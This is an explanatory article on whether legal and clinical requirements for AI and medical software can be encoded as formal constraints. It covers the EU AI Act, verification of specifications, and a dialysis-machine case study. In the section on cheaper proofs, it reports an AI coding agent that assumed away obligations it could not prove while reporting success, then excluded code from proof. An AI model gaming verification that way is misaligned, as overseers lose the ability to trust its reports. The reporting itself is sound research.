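# Whether regulatory requirements for AI can be fully encoded as formal constraints

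## What it means to encode a requirement without loss

Governments, standards bodies and clinical authorities write their requirements for AI systems and medical software in ordinary language. An engineer who wants a computer to prove that a system meets a requirement must first translate it into formulas that the computer can evaluate as satisfied or violated. Judging how much of the requirement the formulas preserve takes legal and medical expertise as much as computer science.

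Some duties go over almost word for word. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, work with the safety requirements of a hemodialysis machine, which filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. One of their examples concerns a bolus, a quantity of fluid that the machine gives in a short time: if a bolus is active and the infused volume exceeds 400 mL, the alarm must activate. Three variables are enough. Two are either true or false (a bolus is active, the alarm is active) and one is a number, the volume in millilitres. With ∧ for "and" and ⇒ for "if ... then", the formula is:

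(bolus active ∧ volume > 400) ⇒ alarm active

Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, is much harder to treat this way. Under the current Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), high-risk AI systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. This wording gives a programmer no variable to declare and no number to compare it with. Providers must declare their accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the article does not specify what level is enough. The preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 74* page, ties that level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

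The dialysis machine's figure of 400 mL presumably reflects a broader clinical demand, that the machine must not overload a patient with fluid. Someone with medical knowledge did the hard part, turning that demand into a number, before any formula existed. Article 15 sets no such number. Its second paragraph directs the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement.

### Requirements, constraints and the remainder

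A requirement is what a law, regulator, standard or clinical authority demands of a system, in ordinary language. A specification states what the system must do precisely enough for someone to check the system against it. A constraint is a formula that a machine can evaluate as satisfied or violated. Constraints are built from predicates, which are named yes-or-no conditions such as "the alarm is active". To encode a requirement is to translate it into a finite set of constraints, and "encoding" refers to both the translation and the resulting set.

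Many duties fall between the alarm and Article 15. Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep the logs that their high-risk systems generate, to the extent they control them, for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The six-month minimum is easy to encode as a constraint, but the appropriate period is not. If the engineer leaves it out, it becomes the remainder, the part of the requirement that no constraint in the encoding captures. A provider whose system called for two years of logs could then delete them after seven months and still satisfy the encoding.

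Verification means showing that a system meets its specification. Validation means showing that the specification, or the system, meets the need it was written to serve. Usage varies. In *Software is Infrastructure*, Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) treat formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, as one form of validation, while the AI Act uses "validation data" to mean data for evaluating and tuning a trained model. The two activities catch different mistakes. Bernardi and colleagues describe a failure in English breast screening in which women missed the invitation to their final routine test. The official report traced it to a mismatch between how the national service specifications expressed age and how the IT system defined it. According to the BBC, some women could get screening only until their 70th birthday, when the service should have run to their 71st. A proof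 that the software followed its own definition of age would have succeeded without revealing the mismatch.

### Comparing what the text permits with what the formulas permit

Take every way in which a system could behave. For the alarm, a behaviour is a single state of the machine. For log-keeping it is a whole history, since no snapshot shows how long a provider kept a file. Let P be the set of behaviours that the requirement permits and E the set that the encoding permits. The encoding can then go wrong in two directions:

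- Behaviours in E but not in P (written E \ P) are missed violations. The requirement forbids them and the formulas let them through.
- Behaviours in P but not in E (written P \ E) are wrongful refusals. The requirement permits them and the formulas reject them.

An encoding is loose if it has missed violations and strict if it has wrongful refusals, and it can be both. It is faithful only if it has neither, in which case E = P.

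In a simplified version of the alarm, the volume can take only six values (100, 200, 300, 400, 500 or 600 mL), a bolus is either active or not, and the alarm either sounds or is silent. That gives 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 states. The requirement forbids the two states in which the alarm is silent during a bolus at 500 or 600 mL, so P has 22 members. Here are four candidate encodings.

| Encoding | States permitted | Missed violations | Wrongful refusals | Result |
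|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolus active and volume > 400 ⇒ alarm | 22 | 0 | 0 | Faithful |
| Bolus active and volume ≥ 400 ⇒ alarm | 21 | 0 | 1 | Strict |
| Bolus active and volume > 500 ⇒ alarm | 23 | 1 | 0 | Loose |
| Volume > 500 ⇒ alarm | 22 | 1 | 1 | Loose and strict |

The encoding in the bottom row permits the same number of states as the requirement but is wrong in two cases. It permits a silent alarm during a bolus at 500 mL, and it requires an alarm at 600 mL when no bolus is active. Equal totals therefore don't show that an encoding is correct, and an evaluator has to check separately for states the encoding wrongly permits and states it wrongly forbids.

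A useless encoding can also eliminate one kind of error. An encoding that forbids everything catches both violations but wrongly forbids all 22 permitted states, while one that permits everything wrongly forbids nothing but misses both violations. Engineers may reasonably prefer one error to the other. A designer who sets the alarm at 350 mL, for example, accepts some needless alarms in exchange for a margin of safety. A legal duty leaves less room for that preference, because an encoding stricter than the law would prohibit a provider from selling something the law allows.

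Under this test, the same encoding of Article 15's accuracy duty can be too loose for one task and too strict for another. The formula "at least 95% of answers are correct" is probably too loose for a task on which ordinary systems reach 99%, and probably too strict for one on which no system has passed 90%. A check on paperwork is even looser. *Article 15*, a page of compliance checks from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no item on whether the system's accuracy, error rates and limits are on record. A very inaccurate system with good records passes that item. This is fine in a list of evidence to collect, but it would be a serious flaw in an encoding of the duty.

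### Why nobody can simply look up P

In the alarm example, P was easy to write down because the requirement was already nearly a formula. Normally nobody has P as a set. There is a text, perhaps some guidance and past decisions, and there are people who can judge one situation at a time.

Comparing two encodings with each other is routine by contrast. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic formulas can all be true together, and gives an example if they can. Hall and Eiers use one to compare two encodings, ρ₁ and ρ₂, of the same requirement. With C for the background facts (flow rates are never negative, for instance) and ¬ for "not", they put two queries to the solver:

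C ∧ ρ₁ ∧ ¬ρ₂

C ∧ ρ₂ ∧ ¬ρ₁

A solution to the upper query is a state that ρ₁ permits and ρ₂ forbids, and a solution to the lower query is the reverse. If neither has a solution, the encodings agree on every state the background facts allow. One of the paper's examples is a temperature range for dialysate, the treatment fluid, with endpoints at 33°C and 40°C. One encoding excludes both endpoints, another includes both, and a third excludes 33°C but includes 40°C. The solver returns exactly those two temperatures as points of disagreement.

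The solver cannot determine which of the encodings matches P, because that depends on what the writers of the requirement meant, or on what is safe for a patient, and the formulas include neither. Hall and Eiers describe this as the lack of an oracle, meaning that there is no existing correct formalization to compare a new one with.

Human experts do not always agree on how a regulation applies. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) reports how five AI ethics experts classified an open-source program under the AI Act. The program segments medical scans and predicts body statistics from them. Three experts read it as high-risk, one as prohibited, and one could not tell. The study used this program because the deciding fact was contestable, so the split does not measure how often experts disagree. It does show that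 P can differ between readers even on whether a system may be sold under conditions or not at all. The difficulty is familiar in compliance research. In an earlier survey that the paper cites, 96 of the 255 studies that reported a challenge named the abstractness of regulations.

Terms with open texture make matters worse, because their meaning does not settle in advance whether they apply to a given case. Where P depends on such a term, it has no definite boundary for an encoding to match.

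The test can still show that an encoding is not faithful, since this takes only one behaviour on which competent readers agree and the formulas give the opposite answer. It can show that an encoding is faithful only if the cases cover every possibility, as the 24 states do.

### Losses that matching verdicts hide

Even if E and P coincided on every behaviour that anyone can list today, the encoding might still lose something, most obviously the purpose of the rule. An alarm that sounds without pause satisfies the formula, which permits all 12 of the states in which the alarm is on, and it also satisfies the sentence read literally. A nurse who knows what the alarm is for would reject the machine. Legal texts often state their purpose. Article 1 of the AI Act names a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights as an aim, and Article 14 gives human oversight the aim of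 preventing or minimising risks. Courts and inspectors can use such aims, which the formula leaves out, to decide cases that the drafters did not foresee.

An encoding can also become incomplete when the law changes. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a ban on certain systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, citing technological and societal developments since 2024. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, and any formulas written from the 2024 text have been incomplete since that day. The accuracy duty in Article 15 shifts without any amendment as the state of the art advances, so there is no set date for updating a fixed threshold such as 95%.

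Encoding a requirement can also change who decides what it means. A provider who picks an accuracy level makes a first interpretation of the law, and a national authority may later interpret it differently. Once software defines compliance as meeting that level, the programmer has in effect decided for both, possibly without noticing. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, a study of two public-sector procurement checklists, leaves several such choices to people from more than one discipline, including which safety guarantees a particular setting needs. The AI Act also reserves some decisions for particular people. Under Article 14, the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation. A constraint can check that the override works, but it can hardly check whether a doctor was right to use it.

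These losses are reasons to keep the original text available to anyone who relies on the formulas. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues report that some researchers on legal requirements want tools that do this. The losses are weaker reasons for not writing formulas. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* makes the opposing case that a requirement nobody can check gives no effective protection.

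### The rules at issue

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set the requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. A system can be high-risk because its use falls in an area listed in Annex III, such as employment. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body.

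None of these duties applies yet. The Act's general starting date was August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and to August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that the standards, common specifications, guidance and national authorities were all late. The legislators thought it unreasonable to enforce the general wording before anyone had supplied the technical detail, which is some evidence on whether the duties can be encoded. Systems on the market before the new dates are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

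Regulation 2017/745 governs medical device software in the EU, and Regulation 2017/746 covers in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples from the body). Both stay in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, so an AI-enabled device that needs outside assessment will face both the device rules and the AI Act from August 2028. This may change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would amend the Annex I list. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, devices would move to Section B, where the high-risk requirements bind only if a further Commission act applies them. Parliament and Council rejected that move in the Omnibus negotiations, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, and the industry association MedTech Europe now hopes to reopen the question through the revision of the device laws.

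### From text to verdict

Getting from a sentence in one of these laws to a verdict on a particular system takes several separate steps. An error in any step can pass unnoticed into the next.

1. Someone reads the text and settles what it demands, including its exceptions, its conflicts with other duties and what must happen after a breach.
2. Someone chooses the predicates, and finds a proxy, a measurable quantity, for each term that nobody can measure directly.
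3. An engineer writes the constraints, or an AI model does so, a practice with the name autoformalization.
4. A reviewer tests whether the constraints match the text.
5. A program verifies the system, or a model of it, against the constraints.
6. Sensors, records or people supply the facts to which the constraints apply, such as whether a bolus is active.
7. An authority decides how much the result counts for, and what to do about harms that no constraint mentions.

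## What a proof against a specification shows

Computers do verification better than any other step between a legal text and a verdict. But the value of a proof depends on what the specification contains.

### The form of a correctness proof

A program's specification usually has two parts. The precondition is a condition on the starting states that the program has to handle, and the postcondition is a condition on the state in which it stops. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, give the usual form of the statement to be proved. For a starting state s and a final state t, it comes to:

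for all s and t: precondition(s) ∧ (the program, started in s, stops in t) ⇒ postcondition(s, t)

In words, every terminating run that starts in a state satisfying the precondition ends in a state satisfying the postcondition. A program that never terminates meets this condition trivially, so engineers prove termination separately. A precondition can also be so narrow that the proof is of little use. Zhai and colleagues had AI agents write and prove specifications for small programs. In two of three attempts at an adding loop, one model proved its claim only for inputs of zero or less.

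A proof can cover infinitely many inputs without running the program on any of them. Take a loop that starts with a total of 0 and a whole number N, adds N, then N − 1, and so on down to 1. The postcondition is that the total equals N(N + 1)/2. The prover works with a summary of the loop: whenever the total so far is S and the next number to add is M, the final total will be S + M(M + 1)/2. One pass changes S to S + M and M to M − 1, so the summary stays true if

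(S + M) + (M − 1)M/2 = S + M(M + 1)/2

The algebra is elementary and holds for every S and M, so setting S = 0 and M = N gives the postcondition for every N. A test with N = 10 confirms only that the total for 10 is 55. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) draws the same contrast between testing, which checks a specification against finitely many inputs, and proof, which checks it against all of them.

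Let B be the set of behaviours that a system can produce. A proof establishes that B lies inside E, the set of behaviours that the encoding permits. A regulator wants to know whether B lies inside P, the set that the requirement permits. This follows from the proof only if the encoding has no missed violations. A strict encoding does not invalidate the inference, but it may make a proof impossible for a system that the law would allow.

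### An empty list is in increasing order

The standard illustration is a sorting program. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IronSpec*, use it to introduce their framework for testing specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. The program takes a list of whole numbers and returns a list in increasing order. A natural postcondition, for every position i except the last, is:

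output[i] ≤ output[i + 1]

A program that always returns the empty list meets this specification. An empty list has no neighbouring pairs that could be out of order, so Dafny accepts the proof. A program could also return [1, 42, 100] when given [1, 6, 7, 2], because the postcondition doesn't require the output to have any relation to the input.

The missing clause is that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. In mathematical terms, the two must be the same multiset, which is an unordered collection that can contain repeats.

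multiset(input) = multiset(output)

A weaker clause would still accept wrong outputs. If it required only equal lengths, [0, 0, 0, 0] would pass as the output for [1, 6, 7, 2]. If it compared ordinary sets, which ignore repetition, [1, 2] would pass for [2, 2, 1]. Requiring the output to equal the input exactly would be too strict. Here is how three specifications treat four possible outputs for [1, 6, 7, 2].

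| Postcondition | [ ] | [1, 42, 100] | [1, 6, 7, 2] | [1, 2, 6, 7] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| In order, same multiset | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| In order, output equals input | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

With the multiset clause, only the correct output satisfies the specification, because there is just one way to put a given collection of numbers in increasing order. The specification in the bottom row is too strict, since no program can satisfy it unless its input is already sorted. That mistake is at least easy to notice, because the proof fails and someone has to find out why, whereas the proof succeeds despite the mistake in the top row.

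Goldweber and colleagues describe the incomplete version as a mistake that many newcomers make, but experienced people make similar ones. Lahiri reports a specification written by GPT-4 for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists and barred duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it strong, yet an empty result always satisfies it. The repair was to require that an element be in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

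### The trusted base

A proof means what it appears to mean only if the specification is right, along with the model of the programming language or hardware, the assumptions about everything outside the proof, and the program that checks the proof. These are all part of what engineers call the trusted computing base, or trusted base.

An error in the formal model of a programming language can be very small. Zhai and colleagues reason about Python programs through a formal description of Python, and an early version computed remainders by a different convention from Python's. For 7 divided by −3, it gave a remainder of 1, where Python gives −2. A proof that relied on such remainders could have been flawless and still not have applied to the program as Python runs it.

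The best-documented example of a proof's assumptions about hardware and other surroundings is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to the machine). Its proofs extend to the C code and, on some processors, to the binary. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the developers assume that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for ARM processors are correct, that roughly 1,200 lines of boot code have left the kernel in a sound initial state, that the hardware behaves as modelled, and that no device overwrites the kernel's memory. They also have a proof that secrets do not leak, which assumes that the model includes every channel through which information could escape. The developers acknowledge that this assumption is false, and the proof does not cover attackers who measure how long operations take.

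The seL4 developers regard the list as an achievement because a reviewer can examine a few small, specific pieces instead of many thousands of lines. This seems right, provided the list is complete and someone does examine the pieces.

The proof checker can also be wrong. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant whose kernel, a small program, makes the final check on every proof. In July 2026 its developers fixed two kernel bugs within a week. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a malicious program could use the earlier bug to get any theorem accepted, including a false one, though such programs already had cruder ways to do that. According to Lean, the later bug could get a false theorem past even comparator, a tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. Ramana Kumar had already used this bug, with AI assistance, to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture,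 a well-known statement about whole numbers. The bug was fixed one hour after it was reported, according to the developers' account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have the same bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit a different bug in each checker.

In September the security firm Trail of Bits got Lean to accept a false proof without any fault in the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses an optional shortcut that lets Lean run compiled code and accept the result as a proof step. For one operation on text, the compiled code returned a whole string where the logical definition gave an empty one. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's theorem. Lean's list of the axioms behind the proof reveals the shortcut, so a careful reader could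 have noticed that the proof also depended on trusting the compiler.

In all three cases, someone searched for the flaw or built a proof to exploit it. A proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger such a flaw. The seL4 developers, who use a different checker, tell worried readers to examine the assumptions first. The errors people have found in verified software mostly support this advice.

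### Errors that passed every proof

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language designed for proof. A tool called GNATprove generates the statements that must be proved to show a SPARK program is correct, called proof obligations, and passes them to SMT solvers. It proved all 49,280 obligations for this software, but the software still contained defects.

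One was in FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. Its Encode routine packs the bits of a message into a series of numbers, and the number of bits in each depends on which of several sizes, called parameter sets, is used. The agent's version always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest set. Every proof obligation passed, as did the smallest set's known-answer tests, which compare the program's output with official answers for given inputs. Only the tests for the larger sets exposed the error.

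Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, though it might be more accurate to call the specification missing. The FrodoKEM proofs covered only run-time errors, such as numbers too large for their storage or reads beyond the end of an array. No proof obligation covered what Encode should compute. For the same reason, the proofs missed an error in the agent's version of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, where the agent had swapped two fields in the formula for the session keys. All the proof obligations passed, but when Philipp connected the program to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the opening exchange worked and the first encrypted packet failed.

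Goldweber and colleagues looked for specification errors in six verified systems that other teams had written in Dafny, and found ten, which the developers confirmed.

| System | Errors | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Encryption SDK library | 2 | Encryption or decryption could return a single zero byte for any input |
| TrueSat, a solver for logical formulas | 2 | One routine could ignore its input altogether |
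| Eth2.0, a blockchain specification | 1 | Part of a routine's output could take any value |
| QBFT, a blockchain agreement protocol | 3 | The model of an attacker was too limited in one way and too generous in another; the rule for new blocks was too loose |
| Distributed Validator protocol | 1 | The model of an attacker was too vague about the votes an attacker can create |
| daisy-nfsd, a file server | 1 | The server could answer certain requests with an error every time |

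The QBFT errors had hidden one another. The protocol should stay safe when some participants are malicious, so its proof needs a model of what those participants can do. The model stopped attackers from passing on certain signatures they had received, but let them use honest participants' signatures they had never received. When Goldweber and colleagues removed the unrealistic limit on passing on signatures, the safety proof failed, and they could construct a violation.

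One part of the method is to tighten a specification slightly and run the existing proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the program does more than its specification demands, and someone has to decide whether the slack is deliberate. It was deliberate in 13 of 61 such cases. A simpler check, for outputs that the specification leaves unconstrained, found five of the ten errors. In those five cases, the programs themselves appeared to be correct, so their users were probably in no immediate danger. But the proofs would not have stopped a later update from breaking the programs, and preventing that is much of the reason to have a proof.

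### Whether a specification leaves only one answer

DafnyCert, a tool from November 2026, turns part of this search into the yes-or-no question of whether a specification permits exactly one output for every valid input. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) calls the specification strong if it does, and weak if it permits more than one output for some input. The tool tries to produce a certificate for one verdict or the other, in a file that anyone can check again with Dafny.

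To certify that a specification is strong, the tool writes a small program that calls the original twice with the same input, then has Dafny try to prove that the results agree. Dafny checks each call using only the specification, not the code, so if the proof succeeds, any two programs that meet the specification must give the same answers. To certify that a specification is weak, the tool alters the original program until it finds a version that can still be proved to meet the specification but gives a different output on some input.

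In one of the weak examples, a program should calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance, but its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462. A program that always returns 0 can also be proved to meet the specification.

Silva and colleagues certified the specifications of 3,910 verified programs from two collections that researchers use to evaluate AI models, and found 3,323 weak and 587 strong. In one collection, a language model had labelled the specifications. Among that collection's files with a single program, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong (70.2%) were weak. Human labels were more accurate, but of 218 programs, 19 had a weak specification labelled strong. The programs are short exercises, so these rates may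 not apply to industrial software.

A certificate of strength shows that a specification permits only one answer, but not that the answer is right. For example, a specification for sorting in decreasing order, with the multiset clause, is strong but useless to someone who wants increasing order. Silva and colleagues found a real specification that determined a unique behaviour different from the one in the task description.

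Weakness is not always a defect. The faithful encoding of the dialysis alarm is weak by this definition because, at 200 mL, both the requirement and the formula allow the alarm to sound or stay silent. Most regulatory duties similarly rule out some behaviour and leave the rest to the provider. DafnyCert would label an encoding of such a duty "weak" whether or not it was faithful. It would be more useful to know whether the formula leaves open only what the law leaves open, but no certificate of this kind shows that.

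### What the proof does achieve

The record of verified code is nonetheless impressive. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied three systems that keep data consistent across several computers and found 16 bugs in more than eight months. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the systems to the network and the disk, three in the verification tools and two in specifications. They also searched for errors in the proved protocols and found none, whereas mature systems without proofs have many such errors.

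A more recent test gave a similar result. AI agents had written lean-zip, a compression program, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, but the proofs cover the compression format too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a test in April 2026 in which another AI agent attacked lean-zip with random and malformed files. About 105 million runs found no memory errors in the verified code, but they revealed one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program depends on, and a crash in the unverified part of lean-zip that reads archive files.

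Proof also reduces how much people have to read. The faulty attacker model in the Distributed Validator protocol was 23 lines long, in a system with 24,747 lines of program and proof. A reviewer can study 23 lines closely, and a domain expert can help if someone explains the notation. The developers had presumably read those lines many times and still missed the error, so review can miss errors even in a short text.

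In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis argues that proposals to prove AI systems safe only move the difficulty, because someone still has to show that the specification and the model of the world are adequate. The speaker also thinks the weights of even a small language model are far too large for these tools to verify. The argument has less force against FrodoKEM, seL4 and the Dafny systems, which are all conventional programs. Moving the difficulty helps when the new question is easier than the old one, as with sorting, where someone can check two short clauses instead of a program of any length. It helps little with another of the talk's examples, a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans, because nobody knows enough biology to write that specification.

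### Cheaper proofs and the errors that remain

Until recently, the main objection to formal proof was the effort it required. Philipp estimates that AI agents cut the human effort by a factor of 20 to 40. A junior developer had needed about six weeks to produce a comparable FrodoKEM implementation and its proof, while supervising the agents took about six hours. Philipp offers this single comparison only as an illustration, but even a much smaller reduction would make proof practical for many more projects.

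Suppose a product would reach its users with 90 errors in the program and 10 in the specification. A complete proof removes the 90 program errors and leaves the other 10. The product is far safer, but all its remaining errors are in the specification, and more proving would not remove them.

Their number may also rise, because the agents now write specifications as well. Philipp's agent at first inserted instructions to assume the obligations it could not prove, and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, it excluded pieces of code from the proof instead. Human review caught the assumptions, but agents can produce specifications faster than people can read them. Zhai and colleagues tested whether AI auditors could help. They prepared 12 defective packages of program, specification and proof, each with a sound counterpart, and all 24 passed the prover. The auditors identified all 12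 defects and accepted all 12 sound packages. With only 12 defects, the true detection rate could be as low as about 76%, and the experimenters had planted the defects themselves.

Philipp proposes that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside their prose and test cases. The errors in FrodoKEM and SSH would then have shown up as failed proofs. Cryptographers could do this fairly easily, since their standards already consist largely of formulas and come with official answers to test against. Article 15 of the AI Act has neither formulas nor official answers, so people who know what the article requires would have to catch any error in encoding it.

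## Numerical safety rules for a dialysis machine

Formal encoding is most likely to work for medical devices. A dialysis machine already measures pressure, temperature and flow, and many of its safety requirements contain thresholds. *The Hemodialysis Machine Case Study* (Mashkoor, 2016) lists 47 numbered requirements for such a machine and describes a treatment session, as a challenge for formal methods researchers. Ten years later, Hall and Eiers ran 64 requirements from this material through VERIMED, their combination of a language model and an SMT solver. Some of the 64 come from Mashkoor's descriptive passages and tables of settings, and two of these later caused problems.

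### From sentences to one model

VERIMED starts from a fixed list of 85 variables. Some are true or false, such as whether the machine is in bypass mode, which diverts the treatment fluid away from the filter. Others are real numbers, such as the rate of blood flow. VERIMED includes this list in every prompt so that formulas written separately use the same names and can be combined.

The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then translates the requirements. Of the 64, 39 take the form p ⇒ q, where p is a condition and q is what must follow. One of Mashkoor's requirements concerns the initiation phase, which includes the treatment itself. If the machine is not in bypass and the actual blood flow is below 70% of the set flow, the alarm must sound:

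(initiation ∧ ¬bypass ∧ actual flow < 0.7 × set flow) ⇒ alarm

With a set flow of 200 mL/min, the threshold is 140 mL/min, so a flow of 90 mL/min requires an alarm unless the machine is in bypass. The other 25 requirements, such as the permitted range for a setting, hold unconditionally.

VERIMED joins all of these formulas, ρ₁ to ρ₆₄, with the background facts C in a single model:

M = C ∧ ρ₁ ∧ ρ₂ ∧ … ∧ ρ₆₄

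The language model produced a version that the solver could read on its first attempt.

### Four checks on the model

The solver then looks for four kinds of defect. In each case the warning sign is that a query has no solution.

| Check | Query | Meaning if there is no solution |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | M | The requirements contradict one another |
| Vacuousness | C ∧ pᵢ | The condition of requirement i can never arise |
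| Violatability | C ∧ pᵢ ∧ ¬qᵢ | The background facts alone rule out a violation |
| Redundancy | (M without ρᵢ) ∧ pᵢ ∧ ¬qᵢ | The other requirements already rule out a violation |

For an unconditional requirement, ¬ρᵢ replaces pᵢ ∧ ¬qᵢ, and the vacuousness check does not apply. The dialysis model was consistent, none of its conditions was vacuous, and every requirement could be violated. Two requirements were redundant.

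Consistency is a weak test because it needs only one state in which all 64 formulas hold. An ordinary treatment with every reading in range is usually enough, since an alarm requirement holds trivially when its condition is false. The test can therefore miss contradictions that arise in other states. For example, Mashkoor's air detector must use an air limit of 0.2 mL for flows of 0 to 200 mL/min and 0.3 mL for flows of 200 to 400 mL/min. If both ranges include 200, the limit at that flow must be both 0.2 and 0.3 mL, but the solver picks another flow and reports that the model is consistent.

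A stricter test, called realizability, checks whether a permitted response exists for every input the machine might receive. No such response would exist at 200 mL/min. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) applied this kind of test to the six components of a generic infusion pump controller. Five passed, and the sixth contained a subtly incorrect requirement.

### An alarm that can never sound

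One of the two redundant requirements is an alarm for low venous pressure, the pressure in the line that returns blood to the patient. With V for this pressure and L for its lower limit, the alarm and the requirement that made it redundant are:

(initiation ∧ V < L) ⇒ (pump stopped ∧ alarm)

V − L ≥ 22.5

Suppose L is 50 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The lower formula then permits only pressures of 72.5 mmHg or more, while the alarm's condition requires a pressure below 50 mmHg. No pressure satisfies both, so the alarm's condition never arises in the model. The vacuousness check did not detect this because it uses only the background facts, but the redundancy check did.

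The label "redundant" is dangerous here because an engineer might take it as permission to delete the alarm. Hall and Eiers warn against doing so and treat redundancy as a reason for the engineer to review whether one of the requirements is too strong.

Mashkoor's text suggests that one is. The 22.5 appears in a passage about how the machine moves its own alarm limit, L. As treatment removes water from the blood, the machine raises L towards V by up to 2.5 mmHg every five minutes, but keeps a gap of at least 22.5. If V stays at 85 and L starts at 50, the gap starts at 35, which Mashkoor calls roughly optimal. Five full steps raise L to 62.5 and reduce the gap to the minimum of 22.5.

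The formula seems to express a duty on the machine as if it were an assumption about the world. A duty is something the machine must bring about, and a faulty machine can fail to do so. An assumption is something engineers take as given about the patient, the fluid or the power supply. The two look alike inside M because the solver treats every formula as true.

As an assumption, V − L ≥ 22.5 means that the patient's venous pressure never comes near the limit, which is false, and the alarm exists for the occasions when it does. Making it a duty at every instant would be no better, since the machine would have to lower the limit whenever the pressure fell, and the alarm would still never sound. The passage makes most sense as a duty on one action:

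machine raises L ⇒ V − L ≥ 22.5 after the change

If a line comes loose and V drops from 85 to 10 while L is 62.5, the machine has broken no duty and the alarm sounds. This diagnosis is the author's interpretation of the two formulas in light of Mashkoor's text, and Hall and Eiers do not propose it.

The other redundant requirement fits the same pattern. It requires the machine to enter bypass when the fluid's electrical conductivity, a measure of its salt concentration, goes outside its limits. Another requirement keeps conductivity between 12.5 and 16.0 mS/cm. That range comes from Mashkoor's table of settings, but the model applied it to the fluid itself, so bypass was never needed. A similar range for temperature, 33 to 40°C, did not disable the temperature alarms, evidently because the model had separate variables for the temperature setting and the measured temperature.

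Such a mistake can spread to anything that relies on M. Hall and Eiers also had the language model answer 65 questions about what the machine must do in a given situation. With s for the situation and a for the answer, VERIMED accepts an answer if this query has no solution:

M ∧ s ∧ ¬a

After up to five retries, 55.4% of the answers passed when the model got no feedback, 80.0% when it was given the requirements it had violated, and 98.5% when it was also given a concrete counterexample. These percentages measure agreement with M. If M rules out the situation, as it does for a pressure of 10 and a limit of 62.5, the query has no solution whatever the answer is. VERIMED would then accept both "no action" and "sound the alarm", unless it first checked that M allowed the situation.

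*The Future of Safety for SaMD* (Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) recommends that makers of artificial organs keep a register of assumptions alongside the properties they want to prove, and monitor any assumption the proof leaves open while the device is in use. With such a register, someone would have had to decide where the 22.5 belonged.

### Five translations of each requirement

VERIMED checks each requirement for ambiguity by having the language model translate it five times with increased randomness. The solver then compares every pair of translations, and if any two differ, VERIMED marks the requirement as ambiguous.

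This happened with 12 of the 64 requirements (18.8%). Some translations differed only at an endpoint, such as exactly 200 mL/min for the air detector. VERIMED gave the language model these points of disagreement and prompted it to reword the requirement until new translations agreed. The rewording put 200 mL/min in the lower range, with the stricter limit of 0.2 mL, which seems sensible.

All 12 requirements eventually reached a single translation, but several settled on a doubtful one.

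| Original requirement | VERIMED's rewording | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The arterial and venous connectors are attached to the patient simultaneously | One is attached if and only if the other is | In Mashkoor's procedure, staff attach the arterial line first |
| A pump doses anticoagulant at the set rate or set volume | It doses at exactly the set rate | The volume option has gone |
| The blood pump stops after returning 400 mL of blood | It stops and remains stopped at 400 mL or more | Mashkoor lets staff repeat the procedure for another 400 mL |

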